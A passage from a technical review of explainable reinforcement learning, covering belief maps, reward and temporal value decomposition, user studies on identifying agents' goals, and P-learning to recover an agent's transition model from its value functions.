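Here Q_t contains the trained values, and Q_I contains bonuses that fade with distance from the current state. The policy based on the combined values, Q_f, follows the suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's own behaviour. Simulating both policies and comparing the results shows the effect of a whole sequence of actions, whereas subtracting rows of a belief map shows only the effect of changing the first action.

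In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for a small grid world. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and liked explanations with plenty of information. The survey did not test whether the explanations helped people understand the agent better.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, object that this method considers only the most likely path and needs a fully known model of the environment. The first point matters in blackjack, where the most likely result of hitting on 10 is a total of 20, but 69% of hits give a different total. Simulation doesn't require either limit, though. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could calculate the probabilities of all paths instead, and they allow for a learned model.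 Ruggeri and colleagues point out that small errors in a learned model build up over a long simulation. They also criticise belief maps for hiding when each event will happen.

### An agent with a false view of the game

Yau and colleagues answer the simulation objection with a badly trained blackjack agent. They trained one agent normally and another on a small, fixed set of stored transitions, then examined both with a total of 7 against a dealer showing 5. The second agent's map after a hit gave much more weight to going bust than a simulation of the real game did, which explained why the agent stuck too early. In another case, an agent's map showed every hit on 15 leading to 20, although in the real game that requires a five, which is drawn on average once in thirteen cards.

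The example shows that a belief map can contain information that simulation in the true environment misses. But one can also simulate in a model built from the agent's own data, as a reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper suggested for agents trained on stored transitions. Suppose the stored transitions include ten hits on 15, eight of which went bust. The true chance of going bust is about 54%, but an agent that keeps replaying these ten hits will settle on values that imply 80%. Anyone who still has the data can build a model with an 80% chance of going bust and simulate the policy in it. If the agent has trained until its values settle, this simulation gives the same expected visits as the belief map.

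The belief map has a clearer advantage when the data are gone or the values have not settled. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the latest hit on 15 has about eight times the weight in the Q-value of one from twenty updates earlier. The belief map uses these same weights, unlike a model that counts every hit equally.

The map can differ from a simulation even when the agent has no false belief. In cartpole, the simulation traces a single path because the physics is deterministic and each run starts from the same position. The map is more spread out, which Yau and colleagues attribute to the coarse division into 162 states, which leaves the agent uncertain about its exact position. Running the simulation from many exact positions within the same state would help separate this uncertainty from mistakes in training.

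### The tests that reviewers wanted

The reviewer who raised the simulation objection thought the blackjack example showed only that one can engineer a case in which the agent's expectations are wrong. The reviewer expected such errors to matter in realistic settings too, but wanted experiments to show it. The meta-review of Yau and colleagues' paper, which summarises the reviewers' judgement, also called the mismatch between the agent's model and the environment a major underlying assumption and asked for evidence that it occurs in the real world. The published version includes the blackjack comparison but no realistic task.

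Another reviewer asked how anyone could confirm or refute the readings of the maps, and suggested either building an agent whose intent is known in advance or using what a map shows to change the agent's behaviour. The badly trained blackjack agent would suit the second test. If its map shows too many busts, a researcher could add hits that didn't go bust to its training data and check whether it then sticks less often. The researcher would have to change the data rather than the map, because the agent doesn't use the map to act. The published experiments include neither test.

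### The cost of a full map

A belief map needs a row and a column for every state-action pair. The cartpole agent has 324 Q-values, so its full map has 324² = 104,976 entries. The taxi agent has 3,000 Q-values, so its map has nine million entries. At eight bytes per entry, the taxi agent's Q-values take 24 kilobytes and its map takes 72 megabytes. A map for a problem with a million pairs would take eight terabytes. Each update also takes more computation, because it changes a whole row instead of one number, although most of the entries may be zero.

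Yau and colleagues accept that their method works best on problems that are small enough for tables and easy to visualise. For larger problems, they suggest mapping concepts instead of states. A chess program's map might record how often it expects to pin a knight, without listing every position in which that could happen. They did not test this idea, and it would weaken the link to the Q-values, because multiplying the map by a list of rewards no longer gives the value if the concepts don't determine the reward. For example, an accurate map of pinned knights could leave out the checkmate that the program was playing for.

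Later surveys cover the method. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a plug-in for value-based agents, because its training fits into theirs, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among five works that explain an agent by the sequence of events the agent expects. Simulation is also still used, for example in *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to answer people's questions about an agent.

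A belief map also has to be part of training from the start. Someone who receives a finished agent without one would have to retrain it, and the retrained agent might learn different expectations. Letcher and colleagues' method works on finished agents, but it generally needs their value estimates for several goals.

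## Splitting values by time and by type of reward, and whether people can use the result

A full belief map is too long to read and often too large to store. An observer who only wants to know why an agent prefers one action needs far fewer numbers. A Q-value is a sum of expected rewards, so a designer can group the rewards by type, by when they arrive or by the events that earn them, and learn a separate total for each group.

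The can-collecting robot on low charge is a good test because searching and recharging both have a Q-value of 4, even though searching carries an even chance of five cans or a flat battery. These values assume that after this one choice the robot always searches on high charge and recharges on low. The discount factor is still 0.5.

### Splitting by type of reward

Many reward functions are already sums of several parts. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of the video game Dota 2, where one reward function adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. An ordinary agent receives only the total. Juozapaitis and colleagues let the agent see each type of reward separately and learn a Q-value for each:

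Q(s,a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s,a)

Here Q꜀(s,a) is the expected discounted total of rewards of type c. The idea builds on *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, in which Erwig, Fern and colleagues had programmers label the types of reward in their code. The robot has two types of reward, cans and rescues.

| Action on low charge | From cans | From rescues | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 5.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
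| Recharge | 4 | 0 | 4 |

This split shows what kind of reward the robot could gain and what it risks in return. Searching brings in 1.5 more from cans but loses the same amount in rescue penalties.

To learn these numbers, the agent has to assume some next action. The algorithm that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, drQ, finds the action m with the highest total over all types in the next state s′, then uses m to update every type:

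Q꜀(s,a) ← Q꜀(s,a) + α [ r꜀ + γQ꜀(s′,m) − Q꜀(s,a) ]

Adding up these updates gives the ordinary Q-learning update, so the parts sum to the usual Q-value. Juozapaitis and colleagues also prove that, for an agent that stores its values in a table, each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy, given the usual conditions for Q-learning. If actions tie, though, the parts can depend on which one the agent takes, as the robot's expected totals of cans and rescues did earlier.

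An older algorithm, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), updates the value of each type of reward using whichever next action is best for that type alone. For a robot that searches on high charge, HRA would calculate the cans part as if the robot also searched on low charge, which gives 8.75, and the rescue part as if it never did, which gives 0. The parts would then add up to 8.75, more than any policy can earn.

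Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the algorithms on a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. The agents trained with a neural network version of drQ found the best route to the larger treasure, and the parts of their Q-values closely matched the exact ones. The HRA agent stopped just below a treasure and kept bumping into a wall until the run ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the run. The gold part of the agent's Q-values was computed as if it could still go back for the gold, and the treasure part as if it could still take the treasure. The separate values for gold and treasure made this mistake visible.

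They also devised a way to shorten explanations that involve many types of reward. Suppose one action beats another by 10, 6 and 1 on three types but loses by 11 and 1 on two others. The disadvantages total 12, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is 10 and 6. The loss of 11 is enough to show why the advantage of 10 would not suffice without the 6. The explanation therefore includes only three of the five numbers, 10, 6 and 11.

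Someone has to choose the reward types in advance, and that choice limits what an observer can learn. The 5.5 from cans includes 2 from cans that the robot expects to find after a rescue returns it to high charge. The table combines these with the cans from a successful search and shows the rescue only as a penalty. Events without a reward, such as recharging, do not appear in the table.

### Splitting by time

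Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split a Q-value by when the rewards arrive. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, replaces the single output for each action with a list of the next N expected rewards and a remainder:

Q(s,a) = E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + … + γᴺ⁻¹E[Rₙ₋₁] + remainder

R₀ is the immediate reward, R₁ is the reward one step later, and so on up to step N − 1. The remainder is the discounted total of everything after that. The parts add up to Q because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. With N = 3, the robot's two actions have these discounted schedules:

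| Action on low charge | Now | One step later | Two steps later | Remainder | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1.25 | 0.9375 | 0.8125 | 4 |
| Recharge | 0 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 4 |

This shows how soon the robot expects its rewards. Towers and colleagues give a similar example of a drone that can go up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a Q-value of 3.26 and going down has one of 3.52. The undiscounted totals are equal, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

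The learning rule takes the list for the best action in the next state and shifts it by one place. A reward two steps after the current action is one step after the next action, so its target is γ times the entry one place earlier in that list. The immediate reward fills the first place, and the new remainder is γ times the sum of the old list's last entry and remainder. For example, searching on high charge has the list 5, 1.25, 0.9375 and a remainder of 0.8125. Recharging leads to high charge, so its list is 0, 2.5, 0.625 and its remainder is 0.5 × (0.9375 + 0.8125) = 0.875. Towers and colleagues found that training only the sum of the list did not produce the correct entries, which makes sense because many lists have the same sum.

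They tested the method by retraining finished agents on three Atari games. Each new agent learned first from its predecessor's stored experience and then from its own, with a penalty for departing from the predecessor's choices. In one set of runs, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout (the originals scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman (2,433). Training ran about 10% slower. The new agents' values were close to the originals', but a new agent could reach a similar value by expecting rewards at different times, so the reward timing it predicts is indirect evidence about the original agent. Recovering reward timing from a finished agent requires other information, such as its values under several discount factors.

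In Space Invaders, the schedule showed a reward about every eight or nine steps, roughly as often as the agent could shoot an alien. The next two rewards appeared as sharp peaks, while later ones were spread over several steps. In Seaquest, a submarine game, firing immediately brought a reward slightly sooner than waiting did, but the schedules then converged. An observer could infer that the agent would probably fire a moment later after waiting.

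A schedule does not show which events produce the rewards. The searching robot's first entry is 1, which looks like a small, safe reward but is the average of 5 and −3. The problem is worse for the Atari agents because their training limits every reward to between −1 and 1, so a dot and a ghost in Ms. Pacman count the same even though they are worth very different numbers of points.

*TalkToAgent* splits values by both time and type of reward. A language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each type of reward separately, and a simulator then shows when each type arrives. This avoids retraining the agent, but it requires a simulator and the reward code, and the language model may choose types that hide what the observer wants to know.

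### Splitting by event and time

Temporal Policy Decomposition, the method of Ruggeri and colleagues, estimates the probability of chosen events at each future step. If every transition belongs to exactly one event k, and each event has a fixed reward rₖ, then

Q(s,a) = Σₕ γʰ Σₖ rₖ Pₕ,ₖ(s,a)

Pₕ,ₖ(s,a) is the probability of event k at step h, counting the current step as 0. The table shows the first three steps after the robot starts a search on low charge.

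| Step | Finds five cans | Battery runs flat | Recharges | Expected reward before discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 3.75 |

This split shows what is likely to happen and when. The 1 in the reward schedule represents an even chance of cans or a flat battery. Multiplying the last column by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 gives the first three entries of the schedule. Stopping after H steps leaves out at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward, and this limit is 1.25 here.

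Like expected visits, these probabilities do not show which events occur together. The robot finds cans at step 1 only if its battery ran flat at step 0, because otherwise it has to recharge. An observer who saw only the table might think the robot could find cans twice in a row.

To learn the probabilities, Ruggeri and colleagues first learn how often each event should occur within the next h steps. Let Fₕ be the expected discounted number of occurrences, with F₀ = 0. The update is

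Fₕ(s,a) ← Fₕ(s,a) + α [ e + γFₕ₋₁(s′,a′) − Fₕ(s,a) ]

where e is 1 if the event has just occurred and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action that the policy would take next. The probability at step h is then (Fₕ₊₁ − Fₕ)/γʰ. For finding cans, F₁ is 0.5 and F₂ is 0.75, so the probability at step 1 is 0.25/0.5 = 50%. Ruggeri and colleagues write that one cannot learn the probabilities directly from data gathered by a different policy. That seems too strong, since the shifting rule in Temporal Reward Decomposition does much the same for rewards.

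Their main experiment used a taxi with limited fuel and a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. Starting with 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish around step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and not collect the passenger until at least step 18. In another position, the taxi preferred to drive south towards the passenger, despite a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel. That figure is plausible because the journey takes six moves and the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

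Ruggeri and colleagues compared the estimates with exact probabilities. The errors were usually tiny, with a mean squared error below 0.001 for every event, but they reached 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it did not choose. A comparison with an unchosen action could therefore occasionally be badly wrong.

The method, like a simulation, describes what happens when the finished policy acts in the environment, so it would not reveal the pessimistic robot's error about its battery. The parts learned with drQ or Temporal Reward Decomposition can reflect such errors because they sum to the values the agent uses to choose actions.

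### A test of whether people can identify the goal

A correct explanation may be useless if people cannot understand it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that asking people whether they understand an explanation is not enough. They propose one test in which researchers train agents on different reward functions in the same environment, show people an explanation of one agent's decision, and ask which goal the agent has. Researchers can then check the answers against the reward used to train that agent.

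Towers, Du and colleagues ran this test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), with 100 online participants and four agents trained to play Ms. Pacman. One agent earned a reward of 1 for each dot it ate, another earned 1 for each energy pill or blue ghost, and a third earned 0.5 for every step it survived. The fourth lost 0.5 for every step it survived, so its best strategy was to lose a life quickly.

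Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. People guessing at random would average 25% accuracy, and about five in 100 of them would get at least three of the four questions right.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Accuracy | People with at least three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situation | A video of the agent acting in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% | 44 |
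| Reward schedule | A chart and description of the next 40 expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most affected the action | 22.5% | 5 |

According to the discussion section, only the videos did significantly better than chance for every goal. This explains why the abstract states that only one method did better than chance, even though reward schedules scored 34.9%. Reward schedules reached 50.5% for the agent that tried to lose a life, but averaged about 30% for the other three.

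Towers and colleagues explain that losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the sign alone. To tell the other goals apart, they had to match the rewards' size and frequency to events in the game. The agent rewarded for surviving should have received rewards on a nearly constant schedule, unlike the agents that had to reach dots or ghosts, so the charts probably contained more information than participants used.

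Even with the videos, many people misidentified the agents' goals. Accuracy was 69.3% for the agent that pursued energy pills and ghosts but only 40.5% for the one that pursued dots, which participants more often mistook for the first. The videos were still the most successful explanation, and they showed no value estimates, so people inferred each agent's goal by watching its behaviour.

The saliency maps misled participants, whose most common answer was wrong for every goal. When participants saw only the next action, they identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" more often than any other answer, which would have raised that score even without a useful explanation.

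### Confidence and accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, and Towers and colleagues found that it was only weakly linked to accuracy. For the videos, accuracy generally rose with confidence, from 31.2% among "unconfident" answers to 60.3% among "very confident" ones. For descriptions of the next action, participants were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, but only about 28% of those were right. Among the very confident answers, accuracy was 20.8%, which is worse than chance.

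People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation were also a poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, videos averaged 3.56 and next-action descriptions 3.50, although accuracy with the two differed by more than 24 percentage points. Reward schedules had the lowest average rating, 3.01, but the second-highest accuracy.

The study used only one game, and participants answered only four questions about each kind of explanation. Some said the task or the explanations were confusing, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly. The researchers also did not test explanations based on reward types or event probabilities. Reward types would be awkward to test this way, because a large bar labelled "eating dots" would nearly give away the answer.

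### Studies of reward bars

Splitting values by type of reward has helped people more when they were asked about an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues showed people agents that drove on a highway or played Ms. Pacman. Some participants also saw bars with the Q-value for each type of reward, which helped them identify what the agents preferred. Choosing informative moments to show also helped in Ms. Pacman, but the bars had a larger effect.

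The bars can show a priority that is not obvious from the reward function. One Ms. Pacman agent earned a reward of only 1 for a normal pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it still concentrated on pills because the maze contained so many. The bars reflected the number of pills because they showed expected totals.

However, Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, the algorithm that Juozapaitis and colleagues had found could give misleading parts. The agents chose actions by the sum of the bars, but the separate bars could describe futures that would not happen together. The participants' success shows that the bars were useful for ranking priorities, but not that they accurately described what the agents would do.

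*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment with mixed results. In it, 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game and then described how it made its decisions. They saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. Pooled together, the participants who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also scored significantly higher than the rest.

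Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent's value estimates included large expected penalties for attacking its allies, even when it was about to attack an enemy. The trained agent attacked allies only when it had no alternative, but during training it had sometimes attacked them at random, and its learning algorithm had included the resulting penalties in its value estimates. Watching the agent would not have shown this error.

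Predicting the agent's next action was harder, and no kind of explanation was best in every situation. At one point, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted incorrectly, apparently because they did not realise how much the agent's own health mattered. At three other points, the people with both kinds of explanation did worst, and some complained of too much information. The agents and interfaces differ too much from those of 2025 to compare the scores directly.

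### Explanations from world models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could work out why an agent had failed. After the agent had learned to make coffee in a small virtual world, the researchers removed, moved or blocked a familiar object. The agent had a world model (a learned transition model), and the researchers trained a second one to infer the earlier state from an action and the state that followed. They used this second model to generate a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the right action.

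All 70 participants watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it, and 37 of them also saw the generated pictures. Those who saw the pictures correctly identified the cause 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for the others. Random guessing would have been right about one time in 16. The pictures helped even in the hardest case, where the missing object was not needed for the coffee, but accuracy with them was only 27.03%.

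These scores are not comparable with the 53.0% for the Ms. Pacman videos. The coffee participants already knew what the agent was supposed to do and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the Ms. Pacman participants had to identify the goal itself. The comparison group received no explanation, so the study does not show whether the pictures would help more than reward bars or a schedule. The researchers had deliberately trained the agent to depend on one fixed layout, which made its expectations unusually easy to contrast with the changed world.

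## Recovering the agent's model of its environment from many value functions

An observer who has only a finished agent cannot go back and record a belief map. The agent's Q-values for a single reward function often fit many transition models. In the earlier drone example, the rewards were 10 for reaching the customer, 5 for leaving the parcel at the depot and 0 for losing it. A Q-value of 5 fits any probabilities (t, 1 − 2t, t) for these three outcomes, in that order, where t is between 0 and 0.5.

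Letcher and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by studying goal-conditioned agents, which have learned values for several reward functions in the same environment. For example, a robot arm might learn to touch any of several points, with separate Q-values for each. The arm's dynamics stay the same when the goal and its rewards change, so a single transition model should fit all the values.

### One equation for each goal

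Suppose the drone has also learned values for a second goal, which gives a reward of 1 for reaching the customer and nothing for the other two outcomes. For this goal, flying has a Q-value of 0.5. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three outcomes, the observer now has three equations:

10p₁ + 5p₂ + 0p₃ = 5

1p₁ + 0p₂ + 0p₃ = 0.5

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

The second equation gives p₁ = 0.5, so t is 0.5. The drone's values imply a 50% chance of reaching the customer, a 50% chance of losing the parcel, and no chance of going to the depot.

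A second goal with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 would not have helped, because the Q-value of flying would be 3t + 2(1 − 2t) + t = 2 for every t. These rewards are the original ones divided by five, plus 1, so they add no information.

The same method works for actions that don't end the run. The observer calculates M for every possible next state s′ as before, but now separately for each goal g:

M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)

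These numbers form a matrix M with one row per goal and one column per state. For a given state and action, let P be the column of unknown transition probabilities and Q the column of Q-values, one per goal. The Bellman equations for all the goals then become

MP = Q

The observer can calculate M from the agent's rewards, policies, discount factor and Q-values. If M has an inverse, then P = M⁻¹Q. The same inverse works for every state and action, because M depends only on where the agent arrives.

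### P-learning

Inverting M is impractical in a large environment and impossible if there are too few goals. Letcher and colleagues therefore introduce P-learning, which starts with a guess at the transition model and improves it in small steps. Q-learning adjusts values to fit the environment. P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts the transition probabilities until they fit the values. When the model is a table, the update is

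P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q)

MP contains the Q-values that the current guess implies, so MP − Q is the error for each goal. Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the error by Mᵀ changes each next state's probability in proportion to that state's entries in M.

If the drone has only its first goal, M is the single row (10, 5, 0). We start by guessing that the drone always reaches the customer, which we write as (1, 0, 0). This guess implies a Q-value of 10, which is 5 too high. With α = 0.004, the update subtracts 0.004 × 5 × (10, 5, 0) and gives (0.8, −0.1, 0), which implies a Q-value of 7.5. The error halves with each step, and the guess converges to (0.6, −0.2, 0).

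That result gives the right Q-value, but a probability of −0.2 is impossible. The basic update doesn't require probabilities to be positive or to add up to 1. Two possible remedies are to move the guess to the nearest valid set of probabilities after every step, or to use a neural network that can output only valid probabilities.

If the initial guess already fits, P-learning leaves it alone. A guess of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) stays where it is, and so does (0.5, 0, 0.5). Letcher and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate, the table always settles at

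P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

Here P₀ is the initial guess and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which equals the ordinary inverse when M has one. The first term comes from the agent's values, and the second is the part of the guess that the values cannot correct. If M has as many independent rows as there are states, M⁺M = I and the second term disappears, so every initial guess leads to the same model. Otherwise, P-learning returns whichever of the best-fitting tables is closest to the guess.

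In the drone example, two goals were enough to find the probabilities of three outcomes only because the observer also used the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. Basic P-learning doesn't use this fact, so with the same two goals it would correctly find p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0 but leave p₃ at its initial value, because both goals give a lost parcel a reward of zero.

For larger problems, P-learning trains a neural network on randomly sampled states, actions and goals. This is easier than Q-learning in one respect, because the Q-values the network has to match never change, whereas Q-learning's targets shift as the agent learns.

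### How many goals are enough

The number of goals an observer needs depends mostly on how many results an action can have. Many of the conditions that Letcher and colleagues prove apply to "generic" reward functions, meaning that rewards drawn at random from a continuous range satisfy them with probability 1, although particular reward functions can fail.

| Environment | Goals that determine the transition model |
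|---|---|
| Finite, each action has one result | 1 generic reward function |
| Finite, each action has at most N possible results, which the observer knows | N − 1 generic reward functions |
| Finite, each action has at most N possible results, which the observer doesn't know | 2N − 1 generic reward functions |
| Finite, any state might follow | As many generic reward functions as there are states |
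| Continuous, each action has one result | A goal region around every point, with the run ending on arrival |
| Continuous, random results | Bell-shaped rewards centred on every point of some region, if the agent follows the same policy for every goal |

In a finite deterministic environment, each action leads to a single state, so the action's Q-value must equal that state's entry in M. The observer only has to find the matching entry. With one goal on a grid of 25 squares, this works as long as all 25 entries are different. If actions have random outcomes, the observer has to solve for up to 25 probabilities, which takes many more equations.

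In the random case, one goal per state is enough for almost every policy, with each goal giving a reward of 1 for reaching its state and 0 otherwise. For any particular policy, this can fail only at a finite number of discount factors. In a three-state example from Letcher and colleagues, M is invertible except when γ is exactly 1/√2 (about 0.71).

The proof for continuous deterministic environments uses the fact that, for any two different points, some goal region contains one but not the other. For that goal, the entry in M for the point inside is exactly 1, because the agent collects its reward there and the run ends. The entry for the point outside is at most γ, because the agent needs at least one more step. The entries for the two points therefore differ for at least one goal.

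That proof needs infinitely many goals. With bell-shaped rewards, which fall off smoothly with distance from the goal, 2d + 1 generic goals are enough if the state consists of d numbers, the values vary smoothly enough, and the agent follows the same policy for every goal. Most goal-conditioned agents change their policy with the goal, and Letcher and colleagues have no proof for that case in continuous environments where actions have random results.

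### When the values contain errors

Learned Q-values are rarely exact. In a finite deterministic environment, small errors do no harm at all. Let Δ be the smallest difference between any two states' columns of M, added up over the goals, and let ε be the largest error in the Q-values of any state and action, added up in the same way. If there are m actions, the observer finds the right next state every time as long as

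ε < Δ / (2(1 + γm))

Errors in the Q-values can shift the Q-value of the action by up to ε and the entries of M by up to γmε, so the right match can look worse by (1 + γm)ε and a wrong one better by the same amount. If the agent follows the same policy for every goal, or has only one goal, the limit on ε rises from Δ / (2(1 + γm)) to Δ / (2(1 + γ)). No method can guarantee the right answer once ε reaches Δ/2.

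When results are random, errors in the values lead to proportional errors in the probabilities. The total error in the probabilities for any action is at most

‖M⁺‖(1 + γm)ε

where ‖M⁺‖ measures how much the inversion magnifies errors. It is large when some goals are nearly redundant. Suppose the drone's second goal had rewards of 3.1, 2 and 1. The Q-value of flying would be 2 + 0.1t, so an error of 0.01 in that value would change t by 0.1. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the same error would change t by only 0.01.

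Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already studied deterministic environments with a single known reward function. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the value of the next state:

V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ

The observer then looks for the state with that value. Adamczyk proves that this works if the errors are small compared with the gaps between states' values, and the limit is the same as for a single goal above. In a small tabular test, nearly exact values gave the right next state for every action. Less precise values led to mistakes, but tasks with wider gaps between values tolerated larger errors.

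In a continuous environment, Adamczyk requires the value to change by more than L per unit of distance between any two states. The error in the predicted next state is then less than (1 + γ)ε/(γL). This condition can hold if the state is a single number, such as a position along a track, and the value always rises in one direction. It cannot hold for a continuous value function on a plane, because different places share the same value, like points at the same height on a map. An observer therefore needs the values for several goals to identify a place.

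### Ties and sparse rewards

These results may seem to contradict Yau and colleagues' theorem about agents with more than one optimal policy. In the theorem's two-branch example, both middle states have a value of 2 and reaching either earns no reward, so they have the same entry in M. An observer therefore cannot tell which of the two states an action leads to.

A generic reward function rules out this coincidence. Even changing one reward from 2 to 2.01 would give the states different entries. Letcher and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the policy, including how the agent breaks ties, which removes the other ambiguity in the example. Their results therefore conflict with the theorem's general wording but not with its example.

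Breaking a tie by such a small amount helps only if the values are precise. The two entries would differ by 0.01, so with almost no discounting, the guarantee would require errors below about 0.01/4 = 0.0025.

"Almost every reward function" also excludes some of the most common ones, because designers choose rewards rather than drawing them at random. They often use sparse rewards, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else, which routinely give several states the same value. On a large open grid, for example, the 12 cells three steps from the goal all tie.

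More goals can make up for this. Adamczyk suggests listing the next states that fit each value function and keeping only those that appear on every list. Suppose an agent on the open grid has three goals, one at a central cell, one three cells to its right and one three cells above it. The observer can tell from an action's Q-values that it leads to a cell three steps from the first goal, which leaves 12 possibilities. If the cell is also two steps from the second goal, only two remain, one just above the line between the first two goals and one just below it. If it is four steps from the third goal, it must be the upper one. Adamczyk also suggests ruling out some candidates by assuming that the agent cannot move far in a single step.

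### Why more discount factors or policies may not help

An agent might instead have values for one reward function under several discount factors. These values show when rewards arrive. If the observer knew Q for every γ, only one sequence of expected rewards would fit. For example, a value of 10γ² can only mean an expected reward of 10 two steps later. Knowing the timing can distinguish some outcomes that have the same value under a single discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 in two steps has the same value as an immediate reward of 8.1, but with γ = 0.5 the delayed reward is worth 2.5 and the immediate one is still worth 8.1.

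However, the timing of a reward doesn't show which state brings it. If a maze has two equally distant exits that each give a reward of 1, heading for the left exit has the same value as heading for the right one under every discount factor. Similarly, the drone's flight brings an immediate average reward of 5 for every t, and the discount factor doesn't affect that average.

Changing the drone's policy doesn't help either, because each flight would still bring an average reward of 5. Letcher and colleagues' earlier example with three permanent outcomes extends this point to runs that never end. A second reward function solves the problem because it changes the outcomes' relative worth.

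### A grid with four rooms

Letcher and colleagues tested their theory on FourRooms, an 11-by-11 grid with 68 open cells, divided by walls into four rooms. They trained neural networks to estimate Q-values and then solved for the transition model. They tested each model by using it to plan routes for two new tasks, which included cells the agent had to avoid.

| Version | What happens when the agent moves | Training goals | Performance on the new tasks |
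|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | It always goes in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Half the time it goes in the chosen direction, otherwise 90° to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | It moves normally, but four cells send it to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the deterministic version, the extracted model had no errors. However, the researchers had subtracted a different random number between 0 and 1 from the reward for each cell so that no two cells tied. The result confirms the theorem about generic rewards, but it doesn't show that one goal would be enough for an ordinary agent rewarded only at its goal.

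In the windy version, the agent's rewards were sparse, but the researchers made the problem easier by restricting the possible next states to the current cell and its four neighbours. This left five unknown probabilities per action instead of 68. For five known possibilities, the theory requires exactly four goals, assuming generic rewards.

The teleporting version did better than the general guarantee, which requires 68 goals. One likely reason is that only four cells have random results. A single Q-value at the top or bottom of its possible range can determine a transition, because probabilities cannot be negative. The planning tests may also have been too easy to reveal errors in the random transitions. In one of the two tasks, the agent had to avoid all four teleporting cells, so a good plan didn't depend on where they led.

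### A robot arm and a car in a valley

The other experiments used continuous, deterministic environments. Reacher simulates a two-jointed arm whose state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to bring the arm's fingertip close to any of four points around its base. The agent received a reward of 1 for arriving, and then the run ended.

The agent's Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. The researchers trained policies inside this model for three new goals: touching a point twice as far from the base, reaching a particular pair of angles and reaching a particular pair of velocities. All three policies did almost as well as the best possible ones in the real environment.

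The model was accurate about velocity even though the agent's rewards depended only on the position of the fingertip. The values do depend on velocity, because an arm already moving towards the goal will get there sooner.

In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The model recovered from the value functions of an agent with four position goals had an error of 0.0067. Planning with this model worked for new goals, such as reaching a high speed or climbing the hill without going too fast.

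Letcher and colleagues then trained a second agent with four velocity goals. The two agents' models differed by only 0.00017, much less than their error of about 0.0072 relative to the true environment. Based on this, they hypothesize that agents trained on a few goals involving only some of the variables tend to encode an accurate model of all the variables that affect those goals.

The theory doesn't guarantee any of these results, because it requires infinitely many goals of this kind. Four goals may have been enough for Reacher because they provide four equations for the four numbers in the next state. Such equations can have several solutions, but usually only one will be close to the current state.

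### The agent's belief or a product of the method

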